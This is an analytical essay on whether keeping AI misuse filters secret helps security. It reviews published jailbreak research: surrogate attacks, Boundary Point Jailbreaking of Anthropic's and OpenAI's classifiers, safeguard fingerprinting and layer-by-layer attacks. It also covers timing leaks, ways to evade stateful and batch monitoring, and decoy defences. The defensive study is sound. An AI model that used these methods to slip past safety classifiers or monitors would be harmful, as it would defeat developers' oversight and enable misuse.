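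Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a zero-sum game. The defender picks a defended or undefended target and the attacker picks a defended or undefended surrogate. For an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the target misclassified these percentages of pictures:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

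Suppose the defender uses the undefended model with probability *p*. The attacker does equally well with either surrogate when

58.16*p* + 30.01(1 − *p*) = 34.84*p* + 36.41(1 − *p*),

which gives *p* = 6.40/29.72, or about 21.5%. The target then misclassifies 36.07% of the pictures whichever surrogate the attacker uses. It may seem odd to leave the model undefended a fifth of the time, but this makes defended surrogates less attractive to the attacker, and undefended models make fewer mistakes on normal pictures.

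Now suppose the defender has to reveal which model it is using. If it uses the undefended model, the attacker matches its attack to that model and the error rate is 58.16%. If it uses the defended model, the error rate is 36.41%, so it chooses that one. That error rate is 0.34 percentage points higher than when the defender can keep its choice secret.

Across nine attacks and two image datasets, transparency made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, transparency made the defender worse off by 0.18 points on ImageNet and did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding the existence of a defense can improve security, which is true in their game, but the effect is very small. A difference of 0.34 points is about 17 of the 5,000 images they used for ImageNet.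 Replacing the defended surrogate in the table with their most robust one would have changed the attacker's result by about as much, from 36.41% to 36.05%.

The transparent defender was also at an artificial disadvantage because it had to announce a single model. Publishing the odds does not hurt the defender in a zero-sum game, so it could have announced that it would use the undefended model 21.5% of the time, kept each draw secret, and held the error rate at 36.07%. The experiment therefore measures how much the defender loses by not randomizing.

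On CIFAR-10, defended models misclassified 12.28% of unaltered pictures. The best attack with an undefended surrogate raised this rate by 4.61 percentage points, and the best attack with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19. Knowing which kind of surrogate to use thus made the attack almost four times as damaging, but the equilibrium value of secrecy against the stronger attack, again VNI-FGSM, was zero.

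Attackers can work out for themselves that the defender is using a defended model, because it has the lower error rate whichever surrogate the attacker uses. If the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, the defender's error rate is 15.68% with a defended model and 85.55% with an undefended one. If the attacker uses a defended surrogate, the rates are 29.47% and 29.82%. A sensible defender will therefore always use the defended model and a sensible attacker will expect it, so hiding the choice protects only against attackers who guess wrong.

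Some attackers may well guess wrong. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier studies of these attacks had used only undefended surrogates, so even specialists had overlooked a much better option. The equilibrium figure therefore probably understates how much secrecy helps against people who haven't thought carefully about the defense. That advantage shrinks as better methods become public, and it doesn't apply to filters that refuse requests openly.

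### Surrogates for filters that attackers can query

An attacker who can query the target can train a surrogate to imitate it, rather than guess which surrogate will resemble it. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defenses for image classifiers against such attackers, who had between 1% and 100% of the training data. The attackers used the defended classifier to label these images, trained a surrogate on the labels, and built their attacks on the surrogate. Seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% compared with having no defense, even though the attackers couldn't see the classifier's weights.

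Training data is also worth keeping secret because it helps an attacker copy the classifier. But withholding it may not stop the attack. Mahmood and colleagues note that an attacker with too little data can generate more and have the target classifier label that too. For a misuse filter, the attacker could have a language model write the examples. The developer would then have to rely mainly on noticing and limiting the queries.

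Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, used a surrogate to attack a commercial filter, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, which reports whether it has detected an attack but gives no score. The surrogate was Protect AI's second detector, which has public weights and reports its confidence. They found which words in a prompt most affected the surrogate's output, changed those words, and sent the result to Microsoft's filter. For comparison, they ran the same eight word-changing methods without the surrogate. They assumed that the attacker could send unlimited queries.

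The surrogate helped a little. Averaged over the eight methods, the share of prompt injections that got past the filter rose from about 64% to 70%, and the share of jailbreaks rose from 13.0% to 14.6%. The test included only 78 jailbreak prompts, so that second increase was little more than one extra prompt. One method improved by a third, but this was an increase of only three prompts, from nine to 12. Another method did worse with the surrogate on both kinds of prompt.

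These modest gains may reflect a poor match between the two filters. Protect AI doesn't train its second detector to recognize jailbreaks, so it gave little indication of which features of a jailbreak Microsoft's filter responded to. An attacker with a closer surrogate might gain much more, and Hackett and colleagues caution that they tested only one hidden filter.

The filter also had weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without studying it. It missed 41% of the unaltered prompt injections. Hackett and colleagues then tried 12 simple ways of disguising the characters in a prompt, none of which required a surrogate or any knowledge of the filter's design. On average, 72% of the disguised injections and 60% of the disguised jailbreaks got through. Some of the disguised prompts may have worked less well on the model itself, which Hackett and colleagues tested less rigorously. But the simple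 disguises were about four times as effective at getting jailbreaks past this filter as the methods that used a surrogate.

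## Experiments that probe hidden safeguards through refusals and errors

The simple disguises that got past Microsoft's filter worked without feedback from it. Stronger filters block nearly everything an attacker tries at first, so the attacker has to learn from the blocks. Refusals can help an attacker find out which safeguard a service uses, build a working copy of its rule, or find one input that gets past it. Warnings that attackers can "reverse-engineer" a filter often don't distinguish between these goals, though misuse requires only the last.

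### How much one bit reveals

A service that blocks a request can't easily avoid revealing that it did so. This gives the attacker at most one bit of information per query, and usually much less. If a fraction *p* of attempts get through, each answer carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. When half of all attempts get through, an answer is worth a full bit. When one in 10,000 does, an answer is worth about 0.0015 bits, so the attacker needs about 680 queries to learn as much as from one evenly balanced query.

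McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Their automated search failed on its own because the input classifier blocked every attempt, leaving the search with nothing to compare. It succeeded only after they found by hand a trick that worked some of the time, which the search then made reliable.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford published in February 2026, gets past the classifier without such a head start. An automated search has to judge repeatedly whether a small change has improved a jailbreak. If the filter blocks both the old and new versions, or lets both through, the attacker can't tell which is better.

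The method therefore starts with inputs that are much easier to get past the filter than the real target, and makes them harder as the jailbreak improves. At each stage it keeps the inputs that only some candidate jailbreaks get past the filter. These inputs lie close to the filter's decision boundary, where a small improvement in the jailbreak is enough to change the result.

If only a fraction *Z* of test inputs can distinguish between the candidates, a batch of *k* randomly chosen inputs contains no such input with probability (1 − *Z*)^*k*. With *Z* at 2% and batches of 50, 36% of batches would not help distinguish the candidates. Selecting boundary inputs avoids this, although finding them also takes queries. In trials on a simple classifier that Davies and colleagues built from a small OpenAI model, the full method took 25,000 to 30,000 queries and was on average five times as fast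 as one that only raised the difficulty gradually. Random text never succeeded within the budget.

### Attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers

Davies and colleagues then attacked two commercial systems, the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the input classifier guarding OpenAI's GPT-5. They had only black-box access, without scores. Human testers had earlier spent about 3,700 hours on Anthropic's system and found only one universal jailbreak.

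| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | November 27, 2025 | November 6–7, 2025 |
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many specific technical details the models gave when asked about biological misuse. The jailbreaks were universal, since they worked on questions the search hadn't used. Further prompting for fuller answers raised the average against Anthropic's system to 68%, and the best of several attempts averaged 80.4%.

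The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, and they fall when those attempts are included. The two columns also use different sets of questions, so GPT-5's higher score doesn't show that OpenAI's classifier was weaker. Davies and colleagues automated only the attack on the classifiers. To stop the models themselves from refusing, they used simple jailbreaks that people had already found.

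A jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse, for example by disguising the request so heavily that the model misunderstands it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced the capabilities of three Claude models by less than 5%, while getting past Anthropic's latest classifier 92% to 100% of the time on 25 harmful biology requests. No other jailbreak in the comparison had both a high evasion rate and so little capability loss.

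Anthropic and OpenAI both confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack of this kind on their classifiers. Anthropic added that the jailbreak would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty. The paper cautions, however, that the method took months to develop, while Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and smaller query budgets. It also notes that the experiments on OpenAI's system ran on accounts exempt from bans, and that ordinary accounts would probably have been closed after repeated flags.

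These qualifications matter a lot for the $330 figure, which covers the queries but not the researchers' salaries. They matter less for whether hiding a classifier's details can keep attackers out permanently, since the attack worked without those details. Hiding them probably increased the number of queries, but by an unknown amount, because nobody has run a matched attack with the weights available. At one query per second, 660,000 queries take less than eight days.

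### What account bans would add to the cost

Suppose an attack needs *N* queries, the filter flags a fraction *φ* of them, the developer closes an account after *B* flags, and a new account costs *c* dollars. The attacker then spends about

*φNc* / *B*

on accounts. Davies and colleagues report the total number of queries but not how many the classifiers flagged, so *φ* has to be assumed. One half is a plausible value, because the method deliberately looks for inputs that pass about as easily as they fail. That would mean 330,000 flags in the attack on Anthropic's system. With accounts at $20 each, the costs are as follows.

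| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | $6,600 |
| 50 | 6,600 | $132,000 |
| 10 | 33,000 | $660,000 |

A ban after 50 flags would thus make the attack about 400 times as expensive. The same rule would add $160,000 to the cost of attacking GPT-5's classifier. If the filter flags only a tenth of the queries, the ban would still add $26,400 to the cost of attacking Anthropic's system, or 80 times the original cost.

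Opening accounts also takes time. An attacker who can open 20 a day would need 330 days to open 6,600, and the developer might replace the classifier several times in that period. Thousands of accounts sending similar streams of half-garbled text would also stand out in batch-level monitoring, the defense Davies and colleagues recommend. The bans probably hinder attackers in practice. McKenzie and colleagues state that their exploratory attacks on Claude Opus 4 would have gotten their account banned if Anthropic hadn't approved the work.

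An attacker who can buy stolen accounts for $1 each would pay only $6,600 under the 50-flag rule. Attackers can also share the cost of a universal jailbreak. If 1,000 people split the $132,000, each pays $132. Bans therefore work best when the developer also notices the finished jailbreak in use and blocks it quickly.

Strict bans would harm some honest users. At the false positive rate of 0.05% that Anthropic measured, someone who sends 100 requests a day gets one flag every 20 days and would take almost three years to reach 50 flags. But false positives are concentrated among people who work on sensitive subjects. If the filter flags a tenth of a virologist's requests and she sends 20 a day, she loses her account after 25 days. A developer could avoid this by having staff review accounts before closing them.

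### The decision to publish

Davies and colleagues told the companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication, and both reproduced it with the institute's help. The paper explains the main idea and includes outline pseudocode, but it leaves out the working code, the jailbreaks that succeeded against the commercial systems, the human-found jailbreaks for the models themselves, and several improvements that made the search faster and more stable. Most of the detailed results concern the simple test classifier, because Davies and colleagues didn't want to publish such insights into the weaknesses of deployed systems.

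Davies and colleagues defend publishing the main idea by arguing that developers can't fix the problem with a single patch, that sophisticated attackers are probably exploring similar methods already, and that defenders need to know to monitor traffic in batches. The claim about attackers is hard to check, but it has some support. The researchers note that a 2018 attack on image classifiers also moved along the decision boundary using only the classifier's final decisions.

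There is also some evidence that the missing details matter. Davies and colleagues watched experienced research engineers try to build the attack from the public paper and concluded that it would take substantial further research. UK AISI's blog post about the work, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, adds that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. Withholding the details therefore probably delays a skilled attacker by at least several weeks and may put the attack out of reach for less skilled ones. The companies could use this modest delay to prepare defenses, and UK AISI reports that both have developed countermeasures to this method.

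Anthropic's early findings suggest that classifiers that read the model's internal activations may resist the attack better than those that read text, and that training a classifier on successful attacks may help it recognize new ones. Randomly switching between two similarly trained classifiers may also help, even though the attack works on each alone. This is a little surprising, since similar training should produce similar mistakes, but the switching may make the feedback less reliable. The attack assumes that the same input always gets the same answer, and Davies and colleagues didn't test it on classifiers with a lot of randomness.

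### Identifying a safeguard by its mistakes

Bare refusals can also reveal which safeguard a service is using. This is most useful to an attacker if anyone can download the safeguard, as with Llama Guard. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed AP-Test to identify which safeguard is in use.

The test relies on false positives. For each public safeguard, Yang and colleagues prepared 50 harmless questions with added text that made that safeguard flag them by mistake, while a general detector of hateful language still rated them harmless. They then sent the questions to a service and counted the refusals. If the safeguard on its own refuses a fraction *r*ₜ of the questions and the service refuses a fraction *r*, the match score is

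(min(*r*, *r*ₜ) / *r*ₜ)².

A score above 0.5 counts as a match. For example, if the safeguard refuses 98% of the questions on its own and the service refuses 90%, the score is 0.84, so the service probably uses that safeguard. If the service refuses only 20%, the score is 0.04. To test for an output filter, the attacker asks the service to repeat the questions, so that they appear in its answer.

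Yang and colleagues tried the test on services they had built from two language models and ten safeguards. In every case, it correctly identified whether each of four candidate safeguards was present, including when the input and output filters were different. The test for Llama Guard also recognized two safeguards that other developers had made by further training the original Llama Guard, with scores of 1.00 and 0.81. A company that adapts a public safeguard may therefore fail to hide which one it started from.

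Testing for one safeguard on both the input and output sides takes about 100 queries, so an attacker would lose only an account or two if the company banned accounts after 50 flags. Hiding which of a few popular safeguards a company uses therefore delays attackers very little. The result doesn't extend to safeguards like Anthropic's, whose weights attackers can't download. Yang and colleagues left out proprietary safeguards and describe identifying them as a harder problem.

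Knowing which safeguard is in use doesn't by itself get a harmful request answered. The test questions are harmless ones that the filter wrongly blocks, so the attacker still has to search the downloaded copy for jailbreaks, which are harmful requests that the filter wrongly allows.

### Copying the rule from fuller answers

Services often accompany a refusal with the reason for it, a safe alternative or a partial answer, and this text can help an attacker train a surrogate. Yao, Xia and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (2025), using a small public Llama model as the surrogate.

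In one version, the surrogate learned to imitate the services' safe answers. In a more successful version, the surrogate wrote answers and the service scored them, which provided much more information than a refusal. The training program then produced new examples similar to those on which the surrogate and the service disagreed most. Queries to the service cost less than $85.

Yao and colleagues report that the surrogates matched more than 92% of the services' rules. This figure comes from multiple-choice questions about ethical values in nine areas, so it doesn't show that the surrogates are nearly complete copies of the filters. Two systems can agree on such questions and still block different requests.

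The other measurements show a looser resemblance between the surrogate and the original. Llama Guard gave ChatGPT's answers to jailbreak prompts an average toxicity score of 0.025 and the surrogate's answers 0.201. A simpler copying method had reached 0.254, so the new method closed only about a quarter of the gap. Across three services, two sets of prompts and three judges, the surrogate's answers were more toxic than the original's in 15 of 18 comparisons.

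The surrogates could also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy. That makes them fairly good filters, but an attacker needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original. Suppose a filter misses 2% of harmful requests, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95% of them. The 5% on which they disagree could include every request the filter misses. The main experiments don't test whether jailbreaks developed on the surrogates work on the original services, which would be the most direct measure of how dangerous the surrogates are.

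It is also unclear what the surrogates copied. An attacker who sees only the final text can't easily tell a filter's decision from the model's own trained refusal, so the surrogate learns the behavior of the whole service. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to get past the service, but it is weak evidence that the filter's rule has leaked.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking works without building such a copy. The 660,000 answers that Davies and colleagues received from Anthropic's system carried at most 660,000 bits, or about 80 kilobytes. Public safeguard classifiers often have 7 to 12 billion weights, which take up many gigabytes, so these answers couldn't determine the weights of a classifier that size, though they might be enough to train a rough imitation. The attack produces text that gets harmful requests through, but the attacker still doesn't know the filter's architecture, threshold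 or written rules.

### Which layer refused

When a service has several layers of defense, an attacker benefits from knowing which one blocked a request. Suppose a service has an input filter, a model trained to refuse and an output filter, and one in 100 candidate tricks works on each. If every refusal looks the same, an attacker who picks a trick for each layer at random has a one in a million chance (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100) of getting all three right. If the service reveals which layer refused, the attacker can solve one layer at a time, which takes about 300 tries (100 + 100 + 100), provided that the three tricks still work when combined.

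McKenzie and colleagues tested their STACK attack on a service they built from a public model, Qwen3-14B, with input and output filters made from another public model. An existing attack that rephrases requests persuasively never got a clearly dangerous request through both filters. STACK combines separate jailbreaks for each layer, and the best of its four versions succeeded on 71% of the requests. The attackers could see which layer had blocked each query, but not any scores or weights. The computing cost about $1,000, not counting earlier trials to choose settings.

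They also considered attackers who can't tell which layer refused. These attackers developed jailbreaks on a surrogate service, with full access to its filters' scores, and then used them on the target. The attack worked on 33% of requests and cost about $30 in computing. It needed just 40 queries to the target per request, so monitoring would be less likely to catch it.

The drop from 71% to 33% suggests that hiding the layer helps, but the two attacks differed in other ways too. The more successful one sent many more queries to the target, while the other relied on the surrogate being similar to the target. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues picked the best transferred jailbreaks by testing them on the target's individual filters, which an attacker facing identical refusals couldn't do. Such an attacker could test combinations on the whole service instead, but that would take more queries.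 The transferred attack also wouldn't have worked on output filters that read an answer while the model is still writing it.

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues found that commercial AI services revealed which layer of defense had blocked a request. Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 showed this directly, while attackers could infer it for GPT-5 from how the block occurred. An immediate block came from the input filter, a written refusal came from the model, and a block partway through an answer or on the next request came from a later check. The researchers attacked the layers separately and got Opus 4 to answer 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and all 100 when they could rephrase the questions. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of the flaws after the researchers reported them.

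McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal even when a filter triggered it. This is one of the better uses of secrecy because a developer can add it to an existing service without weakening any filter. It would help much less against Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which relies only on whether a request got through, although the model's own refusals might make that signal noisier.

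Uniform refusals also make errors harder for honest users to understand. A chemist who knows that an input filter blocked her question can reword it or report a false positive. If every refusal looks the same, she can't tell whether her wording set off the filter by mistake or the model refuses the whole subject as too dangerous. The developer could reduce this problem by giving her a reference number to quote in a complaint, so its staff can look up the cause without showing it to her.

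### Response times

Even when refusals are identical, an attacker can tell which safeguard layer produced them if they take different amounts of time. Suppose an input filter needs 0.2 seconds and the model needs ten seconds to write an answer. A refusal after 0.2 seconds almost certainly came from the input filter, and one after ten seconds from a filter that reads the finished answer.

MasterKey, a 2023 project by Gelei Deng and colleagues, used response times to infer how services such as Bing Chat and Bard filtered their output, a technique borrowed from attacks on databases. Those services have changed a great deal since, so the project is mainly of historical interest. But McKenzie and colleagues still list response time among the ways an attacker could work out which layer of safeguards was triggered, and they cite timing attacks on encryption as a reason to expect such leaks.

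They suggest that developers run each request through every stage even after an early filter flags it. This would use extra computing only on blocked requests. If the input filter blocks 1% of traffic and those requests are of typical length, the model would write about 1% more text. People whose requests are blocked, including by mistake, would wait longer.

Adding a random delay to each refusal is less effective, because an attacker can average it out. If two filters' response times differ by 0.2 seconds and the developer adds random delays with a standard deviation of one second, the average of *n* refusals has a standard error of 1/√*n* seconds. After 100 refusals, the standard error is 0.1 seconds, so the difference between the filters starts to become detectable.

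Output filters are harder to hide in services that display answers as the model writes them, because users can see that a filter has intervened when the text stops halfway. The developer could hide this by holding back each answer until all the checks have finished, but every user would then have to wait for the complete text. If an answer takes 20 seconds to write, the delay would be noticeable, and developers may reasonably decide to reveal the filter instead.

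## Experiments that limit or falsify what attackers learn

A developer who can't hide that a filter blocked a request can still make the block less informative or send a misleading answer instead. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) class such methods as security by obscurity and note that an older name for them is "disinformation". Their examples are gathering training data at varying times and places, using classifiers that are hard to reverse-engineer, denying access to the classifier or its data, and randomizing its output. They put detecting probes in the same group. Security by design instead assumes an attacker who already knows everything and so doesn't need to probe.

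*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) objects that disinformation conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, but only some of these methods do. A developer that picks a filter at random, for example, only has to keep secret which filter it picked. But if a defense relies on attackers mistaking fake answers for real ones, explaining it may remove most of the benefit.

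Uniform refusals work even when attackers know that every layer refuses in the same words, because the attackers still can't tell which layer refused.

### Random answers and random filters

Sethi and colleagues describe a filter that gives its correct answer only 80% of the time, to confuse anyone studying it. If the errors are independent, each answer carries at most

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28

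bits instead of one, so an attacker needs roughly 3.6 times as many queries. The attacker can also send the same request 11 times and take the majority answer, which will be right 98.8% of the time. Meanwhile, a service with ten million harmless requests and a hundred harmful ones would refuse about two million of the harmless ones and answer 20 of the harmful ones, even if the underlying filter were perfect. This is a terrible bargain for a misuse filter.

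A developer could limit the damage by randomizing only the borderline cases, or by choosing at random among several filters that are all fairly accurate. Sethi and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing at random from a diverse set of classifiers made reverse-engineering harder with little loss of accuracy. In another design, each classifier uses a different subset of the features, and choosing among them with equal probability gave the best protection. Both designs satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. However, Biggio and Roli call the extent to which randomization stops an attacker from training a good surrogate an open question. The attacks by Athalye and colleagues on randomized image defenses are another reason for caution.

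The developer can also build a secret key into the preprocessing to determine how a program alters each request before the filter reads it. For example, the key might select ten of a request's 20 measurable features. There are 184,756 possible selections, but two random ones share five features on average. A disguise that works under one key will therefore probably work under many others, whereas a nearly correct key to a good cipher is useless.

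Without any key, an attacker can adapt to the alteration. In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) studied attackers who share a chip with an image classifier and infer from its power consumption which pictures it is processing. As a defense, they replaced each pixel value with a similar one that changes the power signal. The replacement rule was the same for every picture, and anyone could reconstruct it. Attackers who retrained on altered pictures largely defeated the defense. It also reduced the accuracy of the victim's classifier more than that of the attacker's. Etim and colleagues conclude that a robust version would have to vary at random or with the input.

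### Detecting the search for an attack

Attackers who probe a filter usually send many similar queries, and a developer can look for this pattern without judging whether any single query is harmful. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built such a detector for an image classifier. It is "stateful" because it remembers earlier queries. A neural network, the encoder *E*, turns each picture into a list of numbers so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists. For each new picture *x*, the system finds the 50 most similar pictures from the same account and calculates

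(1/50) Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ᵢ)‖,

the average distance to them. If this falls below a threshold, the developer closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

Two standard attacks eventually succeeded every time, but they triggered an average of 288 and 6,377 detections, and the attacker would have lost an account with each one. Chen and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the detector and disguises each query. Their best version used a network trained to make pictures look different without changing the classifier's answer. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections.

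An attacker who knew exactly when a detection was coming could avoid it by waiting until the service deleted the stored queries. If the service stored queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections this way would take 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If it stored each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker could replace the old ones by sending about 970,000 new queries in total. This would cost roughly $1,500, compared with about $20 for the best attack on an unprotected classifier.

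This defense only partly meets Kerckhoffs's standard, because the encoder has to stay secret. Attackers can't query it directly, but they learn a little about it each time they lose an account. Chen and colleagues estimate this at about 5.6 bits per account if the attacker chooses queries well. The developer could reduce it to at most 4.4 bits by closing accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two, but a direct attack might then need only half as many accounts. The change seems worthwhile only if attackers are mainly trying to copy the encoder.

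Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, broke this detector and three later ones. One of the later systems, Blacklight, compares queries across all accounts and rejects similar ones without banning anyone, so opening new accounts doesn't help. But an attacker can infer from each rejection that two queries were too similar. With the new method, the attacker first uses rejections to estimate how far apart queries must be, then continues the attack with queries just far enough apart. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is running, or whether there is one.

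Earlier attacks on Blacklight had almost always failed, but one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time on small images. It averaged 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 against an undefended classifier. At typical prices, the detector added less than a dollar to the cost of that attack, and about $18 in the most expensive case. Feng and colleagues didn't need the new method against the 2019 detector, because faster attacks had appeared since then, two of which used only two or three accounts. These attacks accept any wrong label, which makes them easier than the ones Chen and colleagues tested but closer to what a person evading a misuse filter needs.

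Making Blacklight stricter raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Out of ten million harmless queries, the stricter version would wrongly reject 90,000 instead of 20,000. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a detector of this general kind can catch at a given false positive rate, which limits how much better tuning can help.

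Feng and colleagues also considered replacing rejections with random labels. They expected that attackers could recognize random answers from their distribution, and pointed out that a random wrong label might let an attacker succeed with an unaltered picture. The equivalent in a misuse filter would be answering a harmful request by accident.

A more recent detector appears to resist the 2023 attack better. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that the attack succeeds against this detector only by adding so much noise to the picture that people would notice, which defeats its purpose. This advantage may not carry over to chatbots, because someone seeking forbidden help doesn't care how strange a prompt looks as long as the model can interpret it.

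### Monitoring text traffic in batches

Feng and colleagues also ran a small test on text. An attack that swaps words for synonyms always fooled an undefended classifier but never succeeded against Blacklight. A version that learned from rejections, adding or removing words and spaces until its queries were different enough to avoid a match, succeeded 78% of the time and changed an average of 20% of the words. The researchers call this result preliminary, and the classifier was far simpler than a commercial safeguard. The result still suggests that monitoring for similar texts is weak if the system reveals each match immediately.

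Besides checking for similarity, a developer using batch-level monitoring can count how often the safeguard classifier flags each account, group accounts that share payment details or send related requests at the same time, and look for subjects on which flags have suddenly increased. The developer can also wait days before acting, so that attackers can't tell which queries led to their detection.

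This could work even if attackers know about it. At Anthropic's measured false positive rate of 0.05%, a service with ten million harmless requests a month gets about 5,000 false flags. If these are independent, the monthly total has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71. The attack on Anthropic's classifiers would add 330,000 flags if the classifier flagged half the attack's queries, as assumed earlier. The total would jump even if the attacker spread the queries over thousands of accounts. To keep the increase within three standard deviations, the attacker could trigger only about 210 flags a month, and the attack would take about 130 years.

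The advantage shrinks on a larger service. With ten billion requests a month, there would be five million false flags, and the total might vary by 1% for ordinary reasons, such as a university term starting. An attacker could then hide 50,000 flags a month and finish in under seven months. The developer would have to look at smaller groups, such as new accounts asking about one subject. Secrecy does help here, because an attacker who knew the groups and thresholds could spread the queries to stay just below each threshold. A developer can therefore disclose that it monitors in batches, but has good reason to keep the exact rules private and change them often.

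This reduces honest users' privacy. Chen and colleagues warn that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is partly why they store encodings. With a chatbot, staff who investigate a suspicious group may have to read what people wrote, including medical or legal questions. Some honest work also resembles probing, such as when a programmer testing an application sends hundreds of nearly identical prompts.

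### Answers that only look successful

Automated jailbreak searches usually use a second language model to judge whether they have succeeded. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ProAct, a system designed to fool that judge. When the target model refuses a request, ProAct writes a harmless answer that looks like compliance, such as a meaningless string of symbols presented as encoded instructions. Another model checks whether the fake is convincing and sends it back for revision if not. The attacker's judge then reports success, and the search stops.

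Zhao and colleagues tested four automated attacks on six models. The table shows how often the strongest attack, which works over several turns of conversation, succeeded on one standard set of harmful requests.

| Target model | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99% | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 86% | 33% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 13% |
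| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 29% |

ProAct also worked well with other safeguards. On a different set of requests, the same attack got past an output filter 26% of the time, but it never succeeded after Zhao and colleagues added ProAct.

To show that refusals help attackers, one study traced 100 successful attacks on an input filter and found that 12% had succeeded at the first step and all of them by the fifth. This is weak evidence because counting only successful attacks guarantees a final figure of 100%, and the study didn't compare these attackers with others who got no feedback.

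None of the attackers knew about ProAct. On one benchmark, an average of 69% of the successful defenses occurred because the attacker's judge accepted a fake, which ended the search. An informed attacker could keep searching after an apparent success, so much of this protection might disappear. But the attacker would need a better way to recognize fakes, and a judge built on GPT-5 rated the fakes an average of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance.

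*Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how much it helps to be warned about decoys. Its decoy answers sound harmful but contain nonsensical or unusable steps. HarmBench, a widely used automated judge, flagged 96.2% of genuinely harmful answers and 90.6% of decoys. A stronger judge that was told to look for decoys flagged 78.2% of genuine answers and 36.1% of decoys. If half of all answers are decoys, an answer that HarmBench flags has a 51% chance of being genuine (96.2/186.8), and one that the informed judge flags has a 68% chance (78.2/114.3). The informed judge is better, partly because it is a more capable model, but about a third of the answers it flags would still be useless. People did better, rating the usefulness of decoys at 1.50 on a scale from 0 to 4 and that of genuinely harmful answers at 3.38.

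Simko and colleagues used the decoys to train the model itself. The training discourages both harmful answers and decoys, but discourages decoys less, so a model that fails under attack is more likely to produce something useless. Knowing about the training doesn't give an attacker the information missing from a decoy, so the method depends less on secrecy than ProAct does. Against an attacker that learned from repeated attempts, the training lowered the average success rate in three of four settings, for example from 74% to 53%. In the fourth, the rate rose from 47% to 55%. The training also didn't consistently help against attackers who could tune the model's inputs directly using harmful examples.

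Other projects use deception to gain time or information. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system that gives suspected attackers vague and evasive replies to waste their effort. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes offering harmless bait and watching whether the user pursues it. This test can fail if an attacker has read about the bait and ignores it, or if a harmless user, such as a novelist, pursues it out of curiosity.

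Decoy computers, which security teams set up to attract intruders, also seem to work less well when attackers know what to look for. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an AI attacker recognized publicly available decoys 97% of the time when its prompt listed telltale signs, and 19% of the time without them. But *AgentShield* (2026) found that traps can work even when the attacker knows about them. It gives an AI agent fake tools that no legitimate task requires, so an agent that uses one has probably been hijacked. It was tested in 1,728 runs on four models, with attackers whose knowledge ranged from the defense's existence to its full design. Seven attacks on open-source models escaped detection, and none on commercial models did. The commercial result is limited evidence, because one of the two commercial models named refused every attack. The other was hijacked 43 times, and every case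 was detected. The traps may still work after disclosure because they have to catch the hijacked agent, which sometimes used the fake tools even after the attacker had warned it not to.

Fake answers could be much worse for honest users than refusals. ProAct replaces every safety refusal with a fake answer, including mistaken refusals. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, but they tested whether models follow instructions about things like word counts and formatting, which models rarely have reason to refuse. On the service with 5,000 false flags a month, every false flag would produce a fake answer.

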